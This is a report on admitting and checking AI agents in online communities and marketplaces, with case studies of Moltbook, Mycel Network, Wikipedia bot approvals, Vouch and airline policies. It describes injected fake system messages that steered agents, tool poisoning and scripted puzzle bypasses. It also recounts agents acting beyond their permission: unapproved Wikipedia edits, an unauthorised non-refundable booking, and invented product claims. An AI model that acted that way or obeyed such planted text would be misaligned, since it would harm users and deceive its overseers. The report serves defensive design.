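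Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, propose a penalty that rises with a seller's reputation. They assume that buyers check a trusted seller less carefully, so the same lie draws fewer complaints. If *r* is the seller's reputation from 0 to 1 and *D* is the share of buyers who complain, the penalty is:

*c*(1 + 3.6*r*) × max(0, *D* − 0.075)

The constant *c* sets the overall severity. For the same complaint rate, a seller with a perfect reputation loses 4.6 times as much as one with none. Complaint rates up to 7.5% carry no penalty, which protects honest sellers from occasional false complaints. In simulated markets with four models, this rule gave buyers and honest sellers better results than the other policies tested. The figure of 3.6 depends on an assumption about how fast buyers' vigilance declines, so a real marketplace would need its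 own data.

### When an honest agent changes

An agent can become less reliable after promotion even if its operator means no harm. The operator may install a new model or rewrite the instructions. A thief may take over the account, or the operator may sell it. Making the agent repeat its whole probation after every change would be excessive, so the marketplace could choose from three responses:

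- **Notice:** the operator reports the change and the agent keeps its standing.
- **Partial re-check:** the agent repeats some tests, and the marketplace reviews more of its orders for a while.
- **New probation:** the agent goes back to a newcomer's limits, at least for the tasks affected.

The table suggests when to use each one. The divisions are a proposal and need testing.

| Change | Response | Reason |
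|---|---|---|
| Security fix, or an updated list of materials | Notice | A delay could do more harm than the change |
| New version of the same model | Partial re-check | Much of the old behaviour may carry over, but some may not |
| Different model | New probation | The record describes another model's decisions |
| New tool that can pay, sign contracts or write to shared memory | New probation for tasks that use it | The agent has no record with these powers |
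| New goals or negotiating rules | Partial re-check | The agent may now treat suppliers differently |
| Stolen key or hijacked account | Immediate suspension, new keys, then a partial re-check | The thief may have altered the agent's memory or instructions |
| Sale to another operator | New identity check and new probation | The new owner may have different aims |

The marketplace could partially re-check the agent by giving the old and new versions the same 50 past orders and having a person examine every order on which they differ. If they agree on all 50, the upper bound on their disagreement rate is still 5.8%, so a short period of extra reviews is sensible too.

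Re-checks also delay honest operators. At 20 orders a day, the 72-order test takes about four days even if the marketplace reviews every order. If its operator switched to a new model every month, the purchasing agent would spend about an eighth of its time on probation. The operator might therefore put off updates, including ones that make the agent safer.

An operator could also avoid scrutiny by splitting a major change into many small ones. The marketplace should therefore compare each version with the last one it fully checked. Manifests and attestation can reveal some undeclared changes, but the furniture maker may not know that the company it rents its model from has changed the model. The marketplace should punish deliberate concealment more severely than an honest failure to notice.

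Probation can also miss changes that come through shared tools. Reid and colleagues describe an attacker who slips a harmful update into a tool used by dozens of organisations' agents. Within hours, the agents can start acting on the attacker's instructions, even though no operator has changed anything. They recommend that tool publishers sign their releases. Signatures would expose an impostor, but not someone like Jia Tan, who had permission to publish.

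Selling an account is especially tempting for an operator that no longer needs it. The buyer gets a good record without earning it, and the seller gets paid for a membership it would otherwise abandon. If attackers can age accounts for $7 each, accounts sold this way may also be cheap. The marketplace should make standing non-transferable and check the operator again when payment details or ownership change.

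Even an unchanged agent may do worse when its surroundings change, as in the earlier example of a timber shortage. Competition can also affect honesty. Yang and colleagues found that models under competitive pressure invented product features in 63–80% of listings, even when instructed to be honest. The marketplace should therefore re-check some agents that have reported no changes.

### Safeguards for full members

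Four measures could limit the damage after promotion.

| Measure | What it limits | Main weakness | Cost to honest members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing limits on every member | How much one member can take | Many members can act together | Large deals need special approval |
| Random re-checks | How long abuse goes unnoticed | They may come too late for a single large theft | Reviews and occasional interruptions |
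| Decay of unused standing | The supply of idle accounts with good records | Attackers can keep accounts active with small orders | Seasonal businesses lose standing |
| Human approval for structural changes | Damage to the whole community | Reviewers may be careless or under pressure | Delay |

Standing limits are the most dependable of these because they work whatever causes the harm. In the earlier example, the fraudster with no honest business expected to gain $3,000 at a cost of $2,200. If no supplier could hold more than $2,000 in payments for undelivered timber, the plan would lose money. Like a newcomer's cap, the limit has to cover all of an operator's agents together, and the operator could raise it by posting a bigger deposit. The marketplace could also hold larger payments until delivery.

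Random re-checks work better against repeated abuse. If the marketplace reviews 5% of orders, an average of 19 bad ones get through before a reviewer sees one. That may be acceptable for $50 orders but not for $5,000 ones, so the marketplace should keep reviewing every large order after promotion.

Decay makes it harder to keep a stock of promoted agents for later use. A record can fade with each new rating and, as Hu and colleagues propose, with time. For example, the marketplace could halve the weight of an agent's record after every 90 days without an order. A record of 300 clean orders would then count as 150 after three months and 75 after six, and the upper bound on the failure rate would rise from 1% to 2% and then 4%. A furniture maker that buys timber only in autumn should be able to regain its standing through a short re-check instead of a full probation.

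Human approval is most valuable for changes that affect everyone or are hard to undo, such as publishing shared code or changing who can admit newcomers. Jia Tan created the xz project's GitHub organisation and made their own email address the default contact, which Przymus and Durieux identify as steps towards control. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* proposes that several people review important software so that no one has to trust any single maintainer.

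The approvers also need to be independent of the agent and its operator. Collin accepted Jia Tan as a co-maintainer while he was short of time and under pressure from accounts that were probably fake. The marketplace could require two people to approve these changes, at least one of whom doesn't rely on the agent's work. Such changes should be rare enough that the delay has little effect on honest members.

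## What happened in communities that screened their agents

Only a few communities have tried these safeguards on agents or outside contributors, and only the social network Moltbook has tried them on large numbers of agents. It wrote most of its rules after the agents had arrived.

### Joining Moltbook

Moltbook opened in late January 2026 as a discussion site where only AI agents were supposed to post. Its founder, Matt Schlicht, built the first version with his own agent. According to Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook*, the site claimed 1.5 million agents five days after he started work. They had made about 124,000 posts, so most had never posted.

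An agent registered with a single request to Moltbook's server and received a secret key for later requests. Its human owner then claimed it by publishing a verification message on X. BestHub's early guide, *Inside Moltbook*, mentions only the message on X, but *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) also describes an email check, so Moltbook probably added it later. Neither the message nor the email check established the owner's legal identity. Moltbook didn't check which model an agent ran on either, and only 1.5% of agents named their model in their profiles.

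Many of the agents ran on OpenClaw. After its owner installed Moltbook's instructions, an agent regularly downloaded a checklist from the site and carried it out. Zerhoudi and colleagues compared 41 archived copies of the instruction files to find out when the rules changed.

| Date in 2026 | New rule | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January | At most 100 comments a day, 20 seconds apart | No visible effect |
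| 8 February | At most 3 posts, 20 comments and 1 new community in an agent's first 24 hours | New agents' first-day activity fell by 88% |
| 14 February | No cryptocurrency promotion in the main forum | Such posts fell by 83%, but other posts there fell by about 79% |
| 25 February | A puzzle to solve before a post becomes visible | Posts rose by 160% |
| About 1 March | A new checklist, telling agents not to post "just because it's been a while" | Posts fell by 48% |

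The first agents therefore did not have to serve a probation or solve a puzzle. Accounts of the other early limits conflict. According to BestHub, agents could post up to 50 comments an hour and start one new thread every 30 minutes.

On 31 January, Moltbook did not enforce its written limit on posts. 10a Labs (2026) found in *When Agents Talk* that an account called Hackerclaw published 4,999 posts in one minute that afternoon. A second flood of posts, from Hackerclaw and a related account, contained fake system messages designed to make other agents upvote and follow.

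### The exposed database

The same day, researchers at the security company Wiz found a key to Moltbook's database in code that the site sent to every visitor. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* explains that such a key is safe to publish if the database restricts what each visitor can see. Moltbook had not set up those restrictions, so anyone could edit any post and read the agents' private messages, about 35,000 email addresses and the secret keys of all 1.5 million agents.

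The leak undermined the check on owners. A stranger with an agent's key could post as that agent, no matter who had claimed it. The database also contained the codes that owners used to claim their agents. Moltbook closed the last gap just over three hours after Wiz first made contact. But Wiz warns that posts, votes and reputation scores from while the data was exposed may not be genuine.

Moltbook then went offline for about 44 hours. When it reopened on 3 February, every agent needed a new key, which locked out anyone who had stolen an old one. Changing the keys could not remove malicious text that an agent had already read and stored in memory.

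### How many agents each owner had

Wiz counted about 17,000 owners on Moltbook, which works out at an average of 88 agents each. Moltbook had no limit on registrations, so a short program could have created millions more. Zerhoudi and colleagues, however, found that only eight of the 106,916 X accounts linked to agents owned more than one, and concluded that there were no bot farms.

The two counts cover different groups. Wiz counted every registered agent, and *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) notes that many of these never posted. Some may never have had an owner, since agents were registered before an owner claimed them. Zerhoudi and colleagues studied the profiles of agents seen on the site over 40 days, most of which fell after Wiz's count. Moltbook may also have tightened its rules between the two counts.

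The 106,916 X accounts may belong to fewer than 106,916 people. About 71% had a default picture and no description, and the typical account had no followers. Some owners may not use X much, and others may have opened an account for each agent.

The agents' behaviour is more revealing. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) checked 27,270 agents for signs of shared control, such as identical posts, matching hours of activity and names that differed only by a number. It found at least one sign in 13.7% of them. Some of these may be false alarms, because unrelated agents on the same model can write the same greeting. In the clearest case, *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) found that four accounts had written 32% of all comments, posting about 12 seconds apart.

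A limit of one agent per X account would therefore have been a weak defence against Sybil attacks.

### People posting as agents

Wiz also showed that a person could publish an "agent" post with an ordinary web request, without using any AI. Li used the timing of posts to estimate how often people influenced what agents posted. An agent on a schedule posts at fairly regular intervals, but a person can prompt it at any moment. Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts by the average gap. A ratio below 0.5 suggests a schedule, and one above 1 suggests human prompting.

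Of the 7,807 agents with at least three posts, 26.5% looked scheduled and 36.8% looked prompted. The rest fell in between. Li also traced the origins of six topics that attracted wide attention, such as agents founding a religion. None began with a clearly autonomous agent, and three began with agents that posted irregularly.

The shutdown was a further test because owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing. Li takes this to confirm that people were directing them. But an attentive owner would reconnect an agent quickly even if the agent chose all its own posts. Timing is also a rough measure, since three posts give only two gaps and a slow server can disturb a schedule. The results are good evidence that many agents had human help, but they don't establish exactly how many did.

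### The arithmetic puzzle

Moltbook's puzzle was an arithmetic problem in words, with symbols scattered through the text. For *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), researchers instructed their agents to remove the symbols, find the two numbers and the operation, and send the answer to two decimal places within five minutes. After ten failures, Moltbook suspends the account.

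Five minutes gives a person plenty of time to solve the puzzle, and a simple script can pass the text to a chatbot instead. 10a Labs reports that both methods work. This makes the puzzle much weaker than aCAPTCHA, the timed test described earlier. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026), which covers activity up to 29 March, found that Moltbook still did not verify that its agents were authentic.

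10a Labs dates the puzzle to early February, but it first appears in the archived instructions on 25 February. In the week before, many posts were already marked as verified or pending, so Moltbook was probably running some form of the check before it told agents about it.

Zerhoudi and colleagues judge that the puzzle failed to reduce spam. In the week after 25 February, posts rose from 12,176 to 31,629 a day, and the share flagged as spam rose from 8.3% to 15.6%. But Moltbook loosened its rules on following other agents at the same time, which may have caused some of the increase.

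The totals also include posts that were still waiting for verification. The verified share fell from 60.3% to 27.6%, so verified posts rose only from about 7,300 to 8,700 a day. If unverified posts really stayed hidden, the puzzle hid most of the increase from readers. The totals don't show how much of the spam was among the hidden posts, so it's unclear whether readers saw less of it.

### A probation of one day

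Moltbook's first probation for new agents began with the limits it introduced on 8 February. The average number of actions a new agent took on its first day fell from 32.9 to 4.0, which Zerhoudi and colleagues present as evidence that hard limits work.

The limits probably explain only part of this fall. Posts barely changed, from 3.8 to 3.6 per new agent, so nearly all the decline was in comments, which fell from about 29 to 0.4. A limit of 20 comments can't by itself push the average that low. Comments across the whole site had reached 2.2 million in one day just before the change, then dropped below 10,000 a day soon after, so new agents would probably have commented much less even without the limits.

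The average of 3.6 posts is also higher than the limit of three. Either some newcomers got around the limit, or the study's first day did not match the 24 hours that Moltbook counted.

The probation ended automatically after 24 hours, even if the agent had done nothing. A newcomer was allowed 23 actions in that time. If someone had checked all 23 and found no problems, the result would still be consistent with a failure rate of about 12%.

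Votes on Moltbook did little to discourage bad behaviour. Using automatic labels, Zerhoudi and colleagues found that ten accounts had produced 20.5% of the toxic, manipulative or malicious content in their sample. Those accounts received 80,291 upvotes and 218 downvotes. If Moltbook had promoted agents based on votes, it would probably have promoted some of these accounts.

10a Labs classified 18.3% of 228,684 early posts as harmful. Most of these were in the "manipulative" category, where its software and human reviewers disagreed most often. The 1.5% figure for malicious posts is more reliable because a security expert checked those posts. One post offered agents free access to Claude Opus 4.5 through an unknown server, whose owner could have read everything they sent. 10a Labs did not measure how many agents followed such instructions.

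In its archived instructions, Moltbook had long encouraged agents to upvote good posts, but few did. After upvoting became a step in the checklist, upvotes on comments rose by about 11%, from 4.4% of comments to 4.8%. The server has to enforce limits on newcomers, because a checklist can guide only the agents that follow it, and a person with a script can ignore it.

### New terms after the sale to Meta

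Meta agreed to buy Moltbook on 10 March, as Bloomberg's *Meta to Acquire Moltbook, Viral Social Network for AI Agents* (2026) reported. A few days later, Moltbook replaced its five short rules with formal terms of service. According to Digital Today, the terms make users fully responsible for what their agents do and set a minimum age of 13. A post on X said that Moltbook had also cancelled every agent's key, and owners had to accept the terms and pass human verification to get a new one.

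The terms make it clearer who should be held responsible for an agent, but enforcing them would take a stronger check on operators than an email address and an X account with no followers.

### Mycel Network

Mycel Network is much smaller and has tried a more demanding probation. Its 13 agents publish notes on their work, called traces, and cite and evaluate each other's. The network's *Zero Trust for AI Agents* describes how the rules changed after about 60 days. It appears under the name "sentinel", apparently one of the network's agents, so it is not an independent assessment.

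At first, an agent that completed a seven-day probation and published a few traces had the same standing as the agents that had designed the network, and could immediately take part in decisions about its structure. The network identified this as a weakness but did not report that anyone had exploited it. It cited the xz Utils attack as a warning and argued that an agent could build up a similar record of useful work in days.

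The new system has six tiers.

| Tier | What the agent may do | Minimum time |
|---|---|---|
| Visitor | Read | None |
| Probation | Publish, within rate limits | 14 days |
| Member | Publish freely and discuss governance | 14 days, plus the conditions for graduation |
| Senior member | Propose governance changes and mentor newcomers | 30 days |
| Trusted member | Propose changes to the infrastructure | 60 days |
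| Founding | Decide on the network's architecture | Only for the original agents |

To graduate from probation, an agent must have published at least five traces, two of them cited by established agents, and have no active sanctions or unresolved challenges to its work. A human called the "gardener" must also have verified the identity of the agent's operator. The gardener decides every later promotion too. Senior and trusted members that are inactive for 90 days may be demoted.

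Newcomers to Mycel Network can do useful work from the start, but they take longer to earn powers that could damage the whole network. The network still requires only thin evidence. Five clean traces rule out only failure rates above about 45%, and two friendly members could supply the citations. A 60-day wait would hardly deter an attacker as patient as Jia Tan. Mycel Network acknowledges that such attackers could outlast its waiting periods, and it relies on the gardener to notice them.

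One person can check 13 agents but not thousands. In the week after Moltbook introduced its first-day limits, nearly 9,800 new agents appeared there each day. At five minutes per agent, checking them would take more than 800 hours a day. Mycel Network expects to need more reviewers or some automation if it grows. It also admits that its software does not yet enforce all its limits, so some depend on the agents' cooperation.

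### Wikipedia's bot approvals

Wikipedia has much longer experience of screening automated participants. Its first bot appeared in 2002, and bots now do repetitive jobs such as correcting common misspellings. Wikipedia's bot policy requires every bot to be useful and harmless, to have approval and to use an account of its own. A group of trusted volunteers, the Bot Approvals Group, handles applications in public:

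1. The operator, a named Wikipedia editor, describes the task, how the bot works and how many pages it will edit.
2. Other editors comment, and a member of the group may allow a short trial, often of about 50 edits.
3. The operator reports the results, and editors check the edits for mistakes.
4. If the group approves the bot, its account receives a "bot" label. Lists of recent changes hide edits with this label by default, so a promoted bot also gets less attention.

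On Wikipedia, a bot's approval covers only the task in its application. A bot that corrects misspellings needs a new approval before it can start adding links. An administrator can block a bot that malfunctions, and the group that approved it can withdraw its approval. The operator remains responsible for the bot but may use a pseudonym, so editors know whom to contact but may not know the operator's legal name.

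This process applies only to operators who ask for approval. Anyone can open an ordinary Wikipedia account, and an AI agent can use it to edit. In March 2026, editors found that an agent called TomWikiAssist had been editing this way for weeks, writing several articles and changing others. In a blog post quoted by Gizmodo, the agent wrote that it had chosen the articles itself and made changes without human approval. It called its edits accurate but accepted that it had broken the rules by not applying.

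After an AI agent had published several articles on Wikipedia, a volunteer became suspicious and asked whether it was an AI. According to ForkLog, the agent admitted this at once, and the editor Ilyas Lebleu blocked it. Lebleu said that Wikipedia had been lucky, because other agents may conceal what they are. The case shows that editors can stop an agent once they recognise it, but not how many agents they have missed.

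Later that month, editors adopted a stricter guideline that Lebleu had proposed. It bans using language models to generate or rewrite article text, except for translation and for suggesting improvements to an editor's own writing. Reporters' Lab's *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* notes that the previous version had banned only the creation of whole articles. Under the new guideline, an agent like TomWikiAssist would probably not have received approval even if its operator had applied.

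### Vouch

Open-source projects face a similar problem with code. Writing a plausible contribution used to take some effort, which discouraged people who didn't understand the project. AI tools have removed most of that effort. In February 2026 the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto released Vouch, which lets a project accept contributions only from people its existing contributors trust. Willison describes Vouch as a response to the large number of worthless AI-generated submissions.

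A project that uses *Vouch* keeps a text file of trusted usernames. A collaborator who can change the code can add someone by writing "vouch" in a comment, or block them by writing "denounce". Software checks anyone who submits code against the list and can automatically close submissions from people who aren't on it. Hashimoto's page for *Vouch* calls the system experimental and names one project that uses it, Ghostty.

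A project can either require every contributor to be vouched for or admit everyone except people it has denounced. The second setting is more open but leaves the project exposed to whitewashing.

Vouch was designed for people, and it automatically lets through accounts marked as bots. An AI agent with an ordinary account would need a vouch, but its operator could get one by submitting a few good changes elsewhere and asking a maintainer for help. Vouch has no probation of its own, so a vouched contributor may submit code without further limits, although maintainers can still review and reject it.

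Projects can also share their lists, so a vouch from one counts in another. This spares good contributors from starting again at each project, but it spreads mistakes. If the 95 projects that Kai Gritun approached had shared a list, the agent might have needed to convince only one maintainer. Each project can decide which lists to accept and what happens to a member who vouches for the wrong person.

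### The four systems compared

None of the four systems requires technical proof of which model an agent runs on. The table shows the rules as of the dates given above.

| System | Operator check | Construction check | Limits on newcomers | Promotion rule | Known failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moltbook | A message on X, later also an email address | None; the puzzle tests only simple arithmetic | Caps on posts, comments and new communities, from 8 February | Automatic after 24 hours | Exposed keys, mass posting, people posing as agents |
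| Mycel Network | A human verifies the operator during probation | No published check of the model | Rate limits and no role in governance for at least 14 days | Minimum time, cited work and a human decision | The first probation gave newcomers full standing after a week; software still doesn't enforce every limit |
| Wikipedia's bot approvals | A named editor, who may use a pseudonym | The operator describes how the bot works | A short trial of one task | Approval by a volunteer group | An unapproved agent edited for weeks |
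| Vouch | A collaborator vouches for a username | None; maintainers can review the submitted code | No contributions without a vouch, in the stricter setting | One collaborator's word | No reported failures, but also no published results |

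## Choosing how open the community should be

Moltbook gave newcomers full standing after a day, while Mycel Network makes them wait at least two weeks for a human decision. The better approach for a community depends on how often it would wrongly admit or wrongly reject agents, and on how much harm each mistake would do.

### Comparing the two mistakes

Suppose 2,000 agents apply to the timber marketplace and 100 of them would do harm. An admission check catches 90% of the harmful agents and wrongly rejects 5% of the rest.

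| | Harmful agents | Honest agents |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 100 | 1,900 |
| Rejected | 90 | 95 |
| Admitted | 10 | 1,805 |

The check prevents 90 wrongful admissions but rejects 95 honest agents, so just over half of the agents it rejects are honest, even though it admits 19 in 20 honest agents. It is therefore worth using only if a wrongful admission does more than 95/90, or about 1.06, times as much harm as a wrongful rejection.

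This break-even ratio depends heavily on the share of applicants that are harmful, *h*. If the check catches a share *c* of the harmful applicants and wrongly rejects a share *w* of the others, the ratio is *w*(1 − *h*)/(*ch*). The next table applies the same check to 2,000 applicants.

| Share of applicants that are harmful | Harmful agents stopped | Honest agents rejected | Break-even ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
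| 0.5% | 9 | about 100 | 11.1 |
| 1% | 18 | 99 | 5.5 |
| 5% | 90 | 95 | 1.06 |
| 20% | 360 | 80 | 0.22 |

The amount of harm or good an agent can do matters just as much. On a discussion site, a spamming agent might cost $5 to clean up after, while a good one contributes $50 worth of useful posts. The check would then be worth using only if more than about 36% of applicants were harmful. On a payment network, a harmful agent might steal $100,000 and an honest one might be worth $1,000, so the check would be worth using if more than about one applicant in 1,800 were harmful.

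A gatekeeper rarely knows in advance what share of applicants are harmful, or how many of its rejections were mistakes. The marketplace could find out by admitting a random tenth of the agents that fail the check, under tight limits, and counting how many behave well.

The marketplace also has to decide whose costs to count. Suppose a wrongful rejection costs it $200 in lost commission and the furniture maker $800 in lost savings. If the marketplace counts only its own loss, it will use the check whenever a harmful agent would cost it more than $211. Counting both losses raises the threshold to $1,056. Conversely, a marketplace may check too little if its suppliers bear the losses from fraud.

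### When probation beats refusal

The marketplace could put an agent that fails the check on probation instead of refusing it. To compare the options, suppose a harmful member does $3,000 of damage and a wrongful rejection costs a total of $1,000. Probation limits a harmful newcomer to $250 of damage, as in the earlier exposure example, and costs $108 per agent for 72 reviews. At the end of probation, the marketplace wrongly admits 5% of harmful agents and wrongly rejects 5% of harmless ones.

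| Policy | Damage | Honest agents lost | Reviews | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full standing for everyone | $300,000 | $0 | $0 | $300,000 |
| Refuse agents that fail the check | $30,000 | $95,000 | $0 | $125,000 |
| Probation for agents that fail, full standing for the rest | $66,000 | $5,000 | $20,000 | $91,000 |
| Probation for everyone, with no check | $40,000 | $95,000 | $216,000 | $351,000 |

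Probation works best here as a second chance for doubtful applicants. Using it on everyone costs more than having no safeguards, because the marketplace pays to review 1,900 honest agents and then wrongly rejects 95 of them. Most of that cost comes from the reviews, so the marketplace could still cap the first orders of agents that pass the check and review only a few of them. The totals leave out the cost of the check, which would add the same amount to each of the two middle rows.

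The second chance stops being worthwhile if a harmful newcomer can do more than about $630 of damage before the marketplace stops it. Refusal is therefore better where a single action can do serious harm, such as leaking a supplier's designs. Refusing all the doubtful applicants would also be cheaper if 14 or more of the 90 harmful agents behaved perfectly until promotion and then did $3,000 of damage each.

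### What requiring accounts cost 136 wikis

These figures are invented, and how much a community loses by turning away good participants is particularly hard to guess. Hill and Shaw (2020) provide a good measurement of this loss for people in *The Hidden Costs of Requiring Accounts*, a study of 136 wikis (websites that volunteers write together) on subjects from video games to food. All of them had let anyone edit without an account, then changed a setting to require editors to register and log in, though they could use a made-up name.

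Hill and Shaw compared each wiki with itself in the eight weeks before and after the change, allowing for whether it was already growing or shrinking. They counted an edit as bad if another user later undid it completely. They also measured how long new text lasted by counting each word once for every later version of the page that kept it, up to seven versions. The table gives their estimates for a typical wiki.

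| Weekly measure | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edits that someone later undid | 44 | 10 | −77% |
| Edits that nobody undid | 617 | 409 | −34% |
| Lasting text | 126,000 | 70,200 | −44% |

The account requirement removed a larger share of the bad edits than of the good ones, but few edits were bad to begin with. The typical wiki lost 242 edits a week, of which only 34 were bad. That is about six good edits lost for each bad one avoided, though Hill and Shaw put the ratio at seven. Undoing a bad edit is usually easier than writing a good one, so they advise most communities to keep allowing contributions without an account.

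People who already had accounts also made roughly 37% fewer good edits, even though the only new requirement for them was to log in. Hill and Shaw attribute this to the loss of edits by passers-by, which had prompted regular editors to respond. A community that counts only the applicants it turns away would miss this drop in contributions from existing members.

The wikis chose to make the change, and the study had no comparison group of similar wikis that didn't. The effect also varied, and good edits rose in 50 of the wikis. The results cover only a few weeks, and communities that require accounts from the start may develop differently. But Hill and Shaw cite two other results consistent with theirs. A citizen science project received over 60% more contributions when it didn't require accounts, and an unpublished Wikimedia Foundation study found a 25–30% fall in productivity when contributors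 were asked to register.

The percentages probably don't carry over to agents. Software can fill in forms, so a registration page would deter fewer agents than people, both good and bad. The findings are more relevant to steps an operator has to take personally, such as sending company documents or paying a deposit. Someone who built an agent over a weekend may give up there, much as a reader who wants to add a missing comma gives up at a login page.

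It is less clear whether established agents would also do less if fewer newcomers joined. An agent that posts on a schedule may keep posting at the same rate, but a supplier's agent would have fewer buyers to serve. A bad agent can also do far more harm than a bad edit, which would justify a stricter barrier than a wiki needs.

### Identify the agent or limit the action

One group would refuse any agent that can't prove whom it works for. Indicio, a company that sells digital credentials, made this case in a November 2026 webinar reported in Biometric Update's *Indicio*. In its example, a traveller gives a household assistant her frequent flyer login to watch fares, and one night the assistant spends 120,000 of her miles. Her husband may have asked it about a flight, or someone may have hijacked the account, but the airline can't tell which, because it sees only a valid login. Indicio wants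 the agent to carry proof of who authorised it, based on a credential from a government or bank.

Indicio has products to sell, but the problem it describes is real. Its speakers accepted that blocking every agent would shut out travellers as well as hijackers, and one recommended small trials instead of broad bans.

Amazon goes further and says the business must agree to deal with the agent. It asked Meta to stop its Muse assistant from shopping on Amazon, and when Meta declined, Amazon began blocking Muse on 20 September, according to The Business Times' *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI agent from its retail site* (2026). Amazon also complained that Muse didn't identify itself and seemed to store customers' logins. Meta had said it kept logins in secure storage where Muse couldn't see them, and that Muse asked users before taking sensitive actions (Digital Trends' *Amazon just kicked Meta’s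 AI shopper out of the digital mall* gives both sides).

The opposing view is that a service should admit any agent and limit what it can do. The main argument for this is that a service often can't tell an agent from its user, so a ban mostly catches agents that announce themselves and may encourage agents to hide. In 2025 Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity, alleging that it had concealed its shopping agents after Amazon asked it to remove them. A spending cap or a cancellation period applies to every customer, so the service doesn't have to identify which ones are agents.

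The service has to enforce these limits itself, because an agent's own safeguards can fail. Biometric Update mentions a report that Muse booked a non-refundable Airbnb without permission during testing by Meta's staff. Meta described the problems its staff had found as isolated incidents.

Limits do little about harm that nobody can reverse, such as a leaked price list, and each extra confirmation makes an agent less convenient. The combination of identity checks and limits that Loosemore recommends seems the most sensible for a marketplace. The marketplace could let unidentified agents place small orders that suppliers can cancel, and require a verified operator for everything else. Identity checks also reduce privacy, which is another reason to use them only for the actions that need them.

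### United and Delta

Two American airlines made opposite choices in November 2026 about how open to be to strangers' software. Airlines are businesses with customers, not communities of agents, but they face the same question.

Since 11 November, United has required written permission for any agent that searches, books or buys on its website or app, even if a person approves every step. Search Engine Journal's *United Requires Permission For AI Agents, Keeps Search Indexing Open* adds that the rule covers agents that work through travel agencies, and that United can cancel their bookings without notice. Search engines and tools for disabled users are exempt. When the rule took effect, United had not authorised any outside agent.

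United said that sharing a login with an agent could expose personal information and lead to unintended purchases. It also said that federal rules require a person to confirm at check-in that their bags contain no banned items. Commercial motives probably played a part too. The airline's chief executive, Scott Kirby, said, "I don't want to create another middleman." In CBS News' *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers*, the analyst Henry Harteveldt pointed out that flight searches cost airlines money and that agents make a lot of them.

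Delta lets AI tools complete certain bookings if they authenticate properly, and holds customers responsible for authorising what the tools do (Travel Noire's *United Airlines Bans Unauthorized AI Agents From Booking Flights*). Its chief executive, Ed Bastian, said Delta knows who its customer is but not who the customer's agent is, and allows only actions it knows the customer wants. His example was checking in for a flight, which United says requires a human (Shaikh, in *Ed Bastian Says Delta Will Take ‘Nuanced’ Approach to AI Agents*).

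United avoids wrongful admissions by turning away every agent it hasn't approved, including honest ones. Delta accepts more agents and passes much of the risk to its customers. This gives customers a reason to choose their agents carefully, but it doesn't make the agents safer, and a customer can't easily tell which agent will misread a date.

It is too early to say which policy works better, because both airlines report few bookings by agents. Engadget's *United is restricting AI agents from booking flights* reports that agents accounted for 500 food orders and four rides out of the 320 million trips and deliveries Uber handled in the week of Halloween. Refusing agents costs a business almost nothing at that level, but the cost would grow if more customers used them. United also hasn't explained how it detects agents, so its ban may miss those that look like ordinary customers.

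Southwest chose a middle option, letting customers search for flights in ChatGPT but requiring them to complete the purchase on its own website. A marketplace could similarly let unidentified agents request quotes but allow only people to place orders.

### Who controls the gate

A third group worries more about the gatekeeper than about the agents, because a company that decides which agents may enter can favour its own. Amazon builds shopping agents while blocking Muse, and it applies a stricter rule to others than to itself. It says outside agents need a seller's agreement before they buy on its site, but its own Buy for Me tool shops on other companies' sites unless brands opt out. Amazon may have honest reasons for caution, since its chief executive has complained that shopping agents often get prices wrong. But agents could also send shoppers to its competitors, and outsiders can't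 tell which reason matters more.

In August 2026, a US appeals court ruled in the Perplexity case that, under federal anti-hacking law, the user who instructs an agent is the one accessing Amazon's systems, not the company that makes the agent (Under30CEO's *Agentic Commerce Fight*). The ruling limits Amazon's use of that law, but Amazon can still rely on its terms of use.

Gatekeepers can also become powerful by serving many websites at once. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many sites, helps them recognise agents that sign their requests. The first outside agents it approved were ChatGPT agent, Goose, Browserbase and Anchor Browser (Cloudflare's *The age of agents*). Nemethi (2025), in *Web Bot Auth, not for agents*, supports signed requests but objects that this scheme lets Cloudflare both judge agents and control their access to sites. Cloudflare has since proposed a format for lists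 of agents that anyone can publish and any website can import. This would spread the power only if websites used lists from several publishers. If most kept the default list, its publisher would still decide which agents could reach them.

Small operators are at a disadvantage even with a neutral gatekeeper. If verification and a security review cost each operator $500, a workshop with one agent pays $500 per agent, while a firm with 10,000 pays five cents. The check may also make more mistakes about small operators because their software is less familiar. In the opening example, suppose a sixth of the honest applicants are small workshops. If the check wrongly rejects 20% of them and 2% of the others, the overall rate is still 5%, but workshops account for two-thirds of the wrongful rejections. The marketplace should therefore track rejections by operator size and offer a cheaper way in,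 such as a longer probation with low limits.

A draft American law would require large online platforms to admit, on fair and non-discriminatory terms, agents that act for individuals, according to the *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* (2026) from Senator Warner's office. A platform with its own agent would have to give outside agents equivalent access. Platforms could still charge for excessive traffic and refuse an agent on privacy or security grounds, but they would have to publish their standards and explain each refusal. The agent's provider would have 14 days to fix the problem and could appeal to the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency.

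The bill would also restrict these platforms to agents registered with the FTC. The agency would have up to 180 days to evaluate each agent, a delay that a large company could withstand more easily than a new developer. The bill probably wouldn't help the furniture maker's agent, because that agent acts for a business. Even so, the duties to give reasons, allow time for repairs and hear appeals would be good rules for a marketplace to adopt voluntarily.

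### Matching the check to the setting

The four settings in the table below would all be semi-open in Davidsson's scheme, but they differ in how much harm one agent can do and how easily someone can undo it. Payments is one of the strictest settings. PYMNTS's *United Blocks AI Agents as Airbnb and OpenAI Build Their Own* reports that the bank JPMorgan Chase barred outside agents from acting in customers' accounts a month before United's ban.

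The levels in the table are meant for a gatekeeper that can enforce limits after entry. Reid and colleagues stress that an organisation has fewer controls of its own as agents operate more openly. A community that can't cap or reverse an agent's actions should use a stricter entry check than the one in the table. The levels are a judgement based on the costs and evidence above, and nobody has tested them as a set.

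| Setting | Check before entry | Limits after entry | Reasons |
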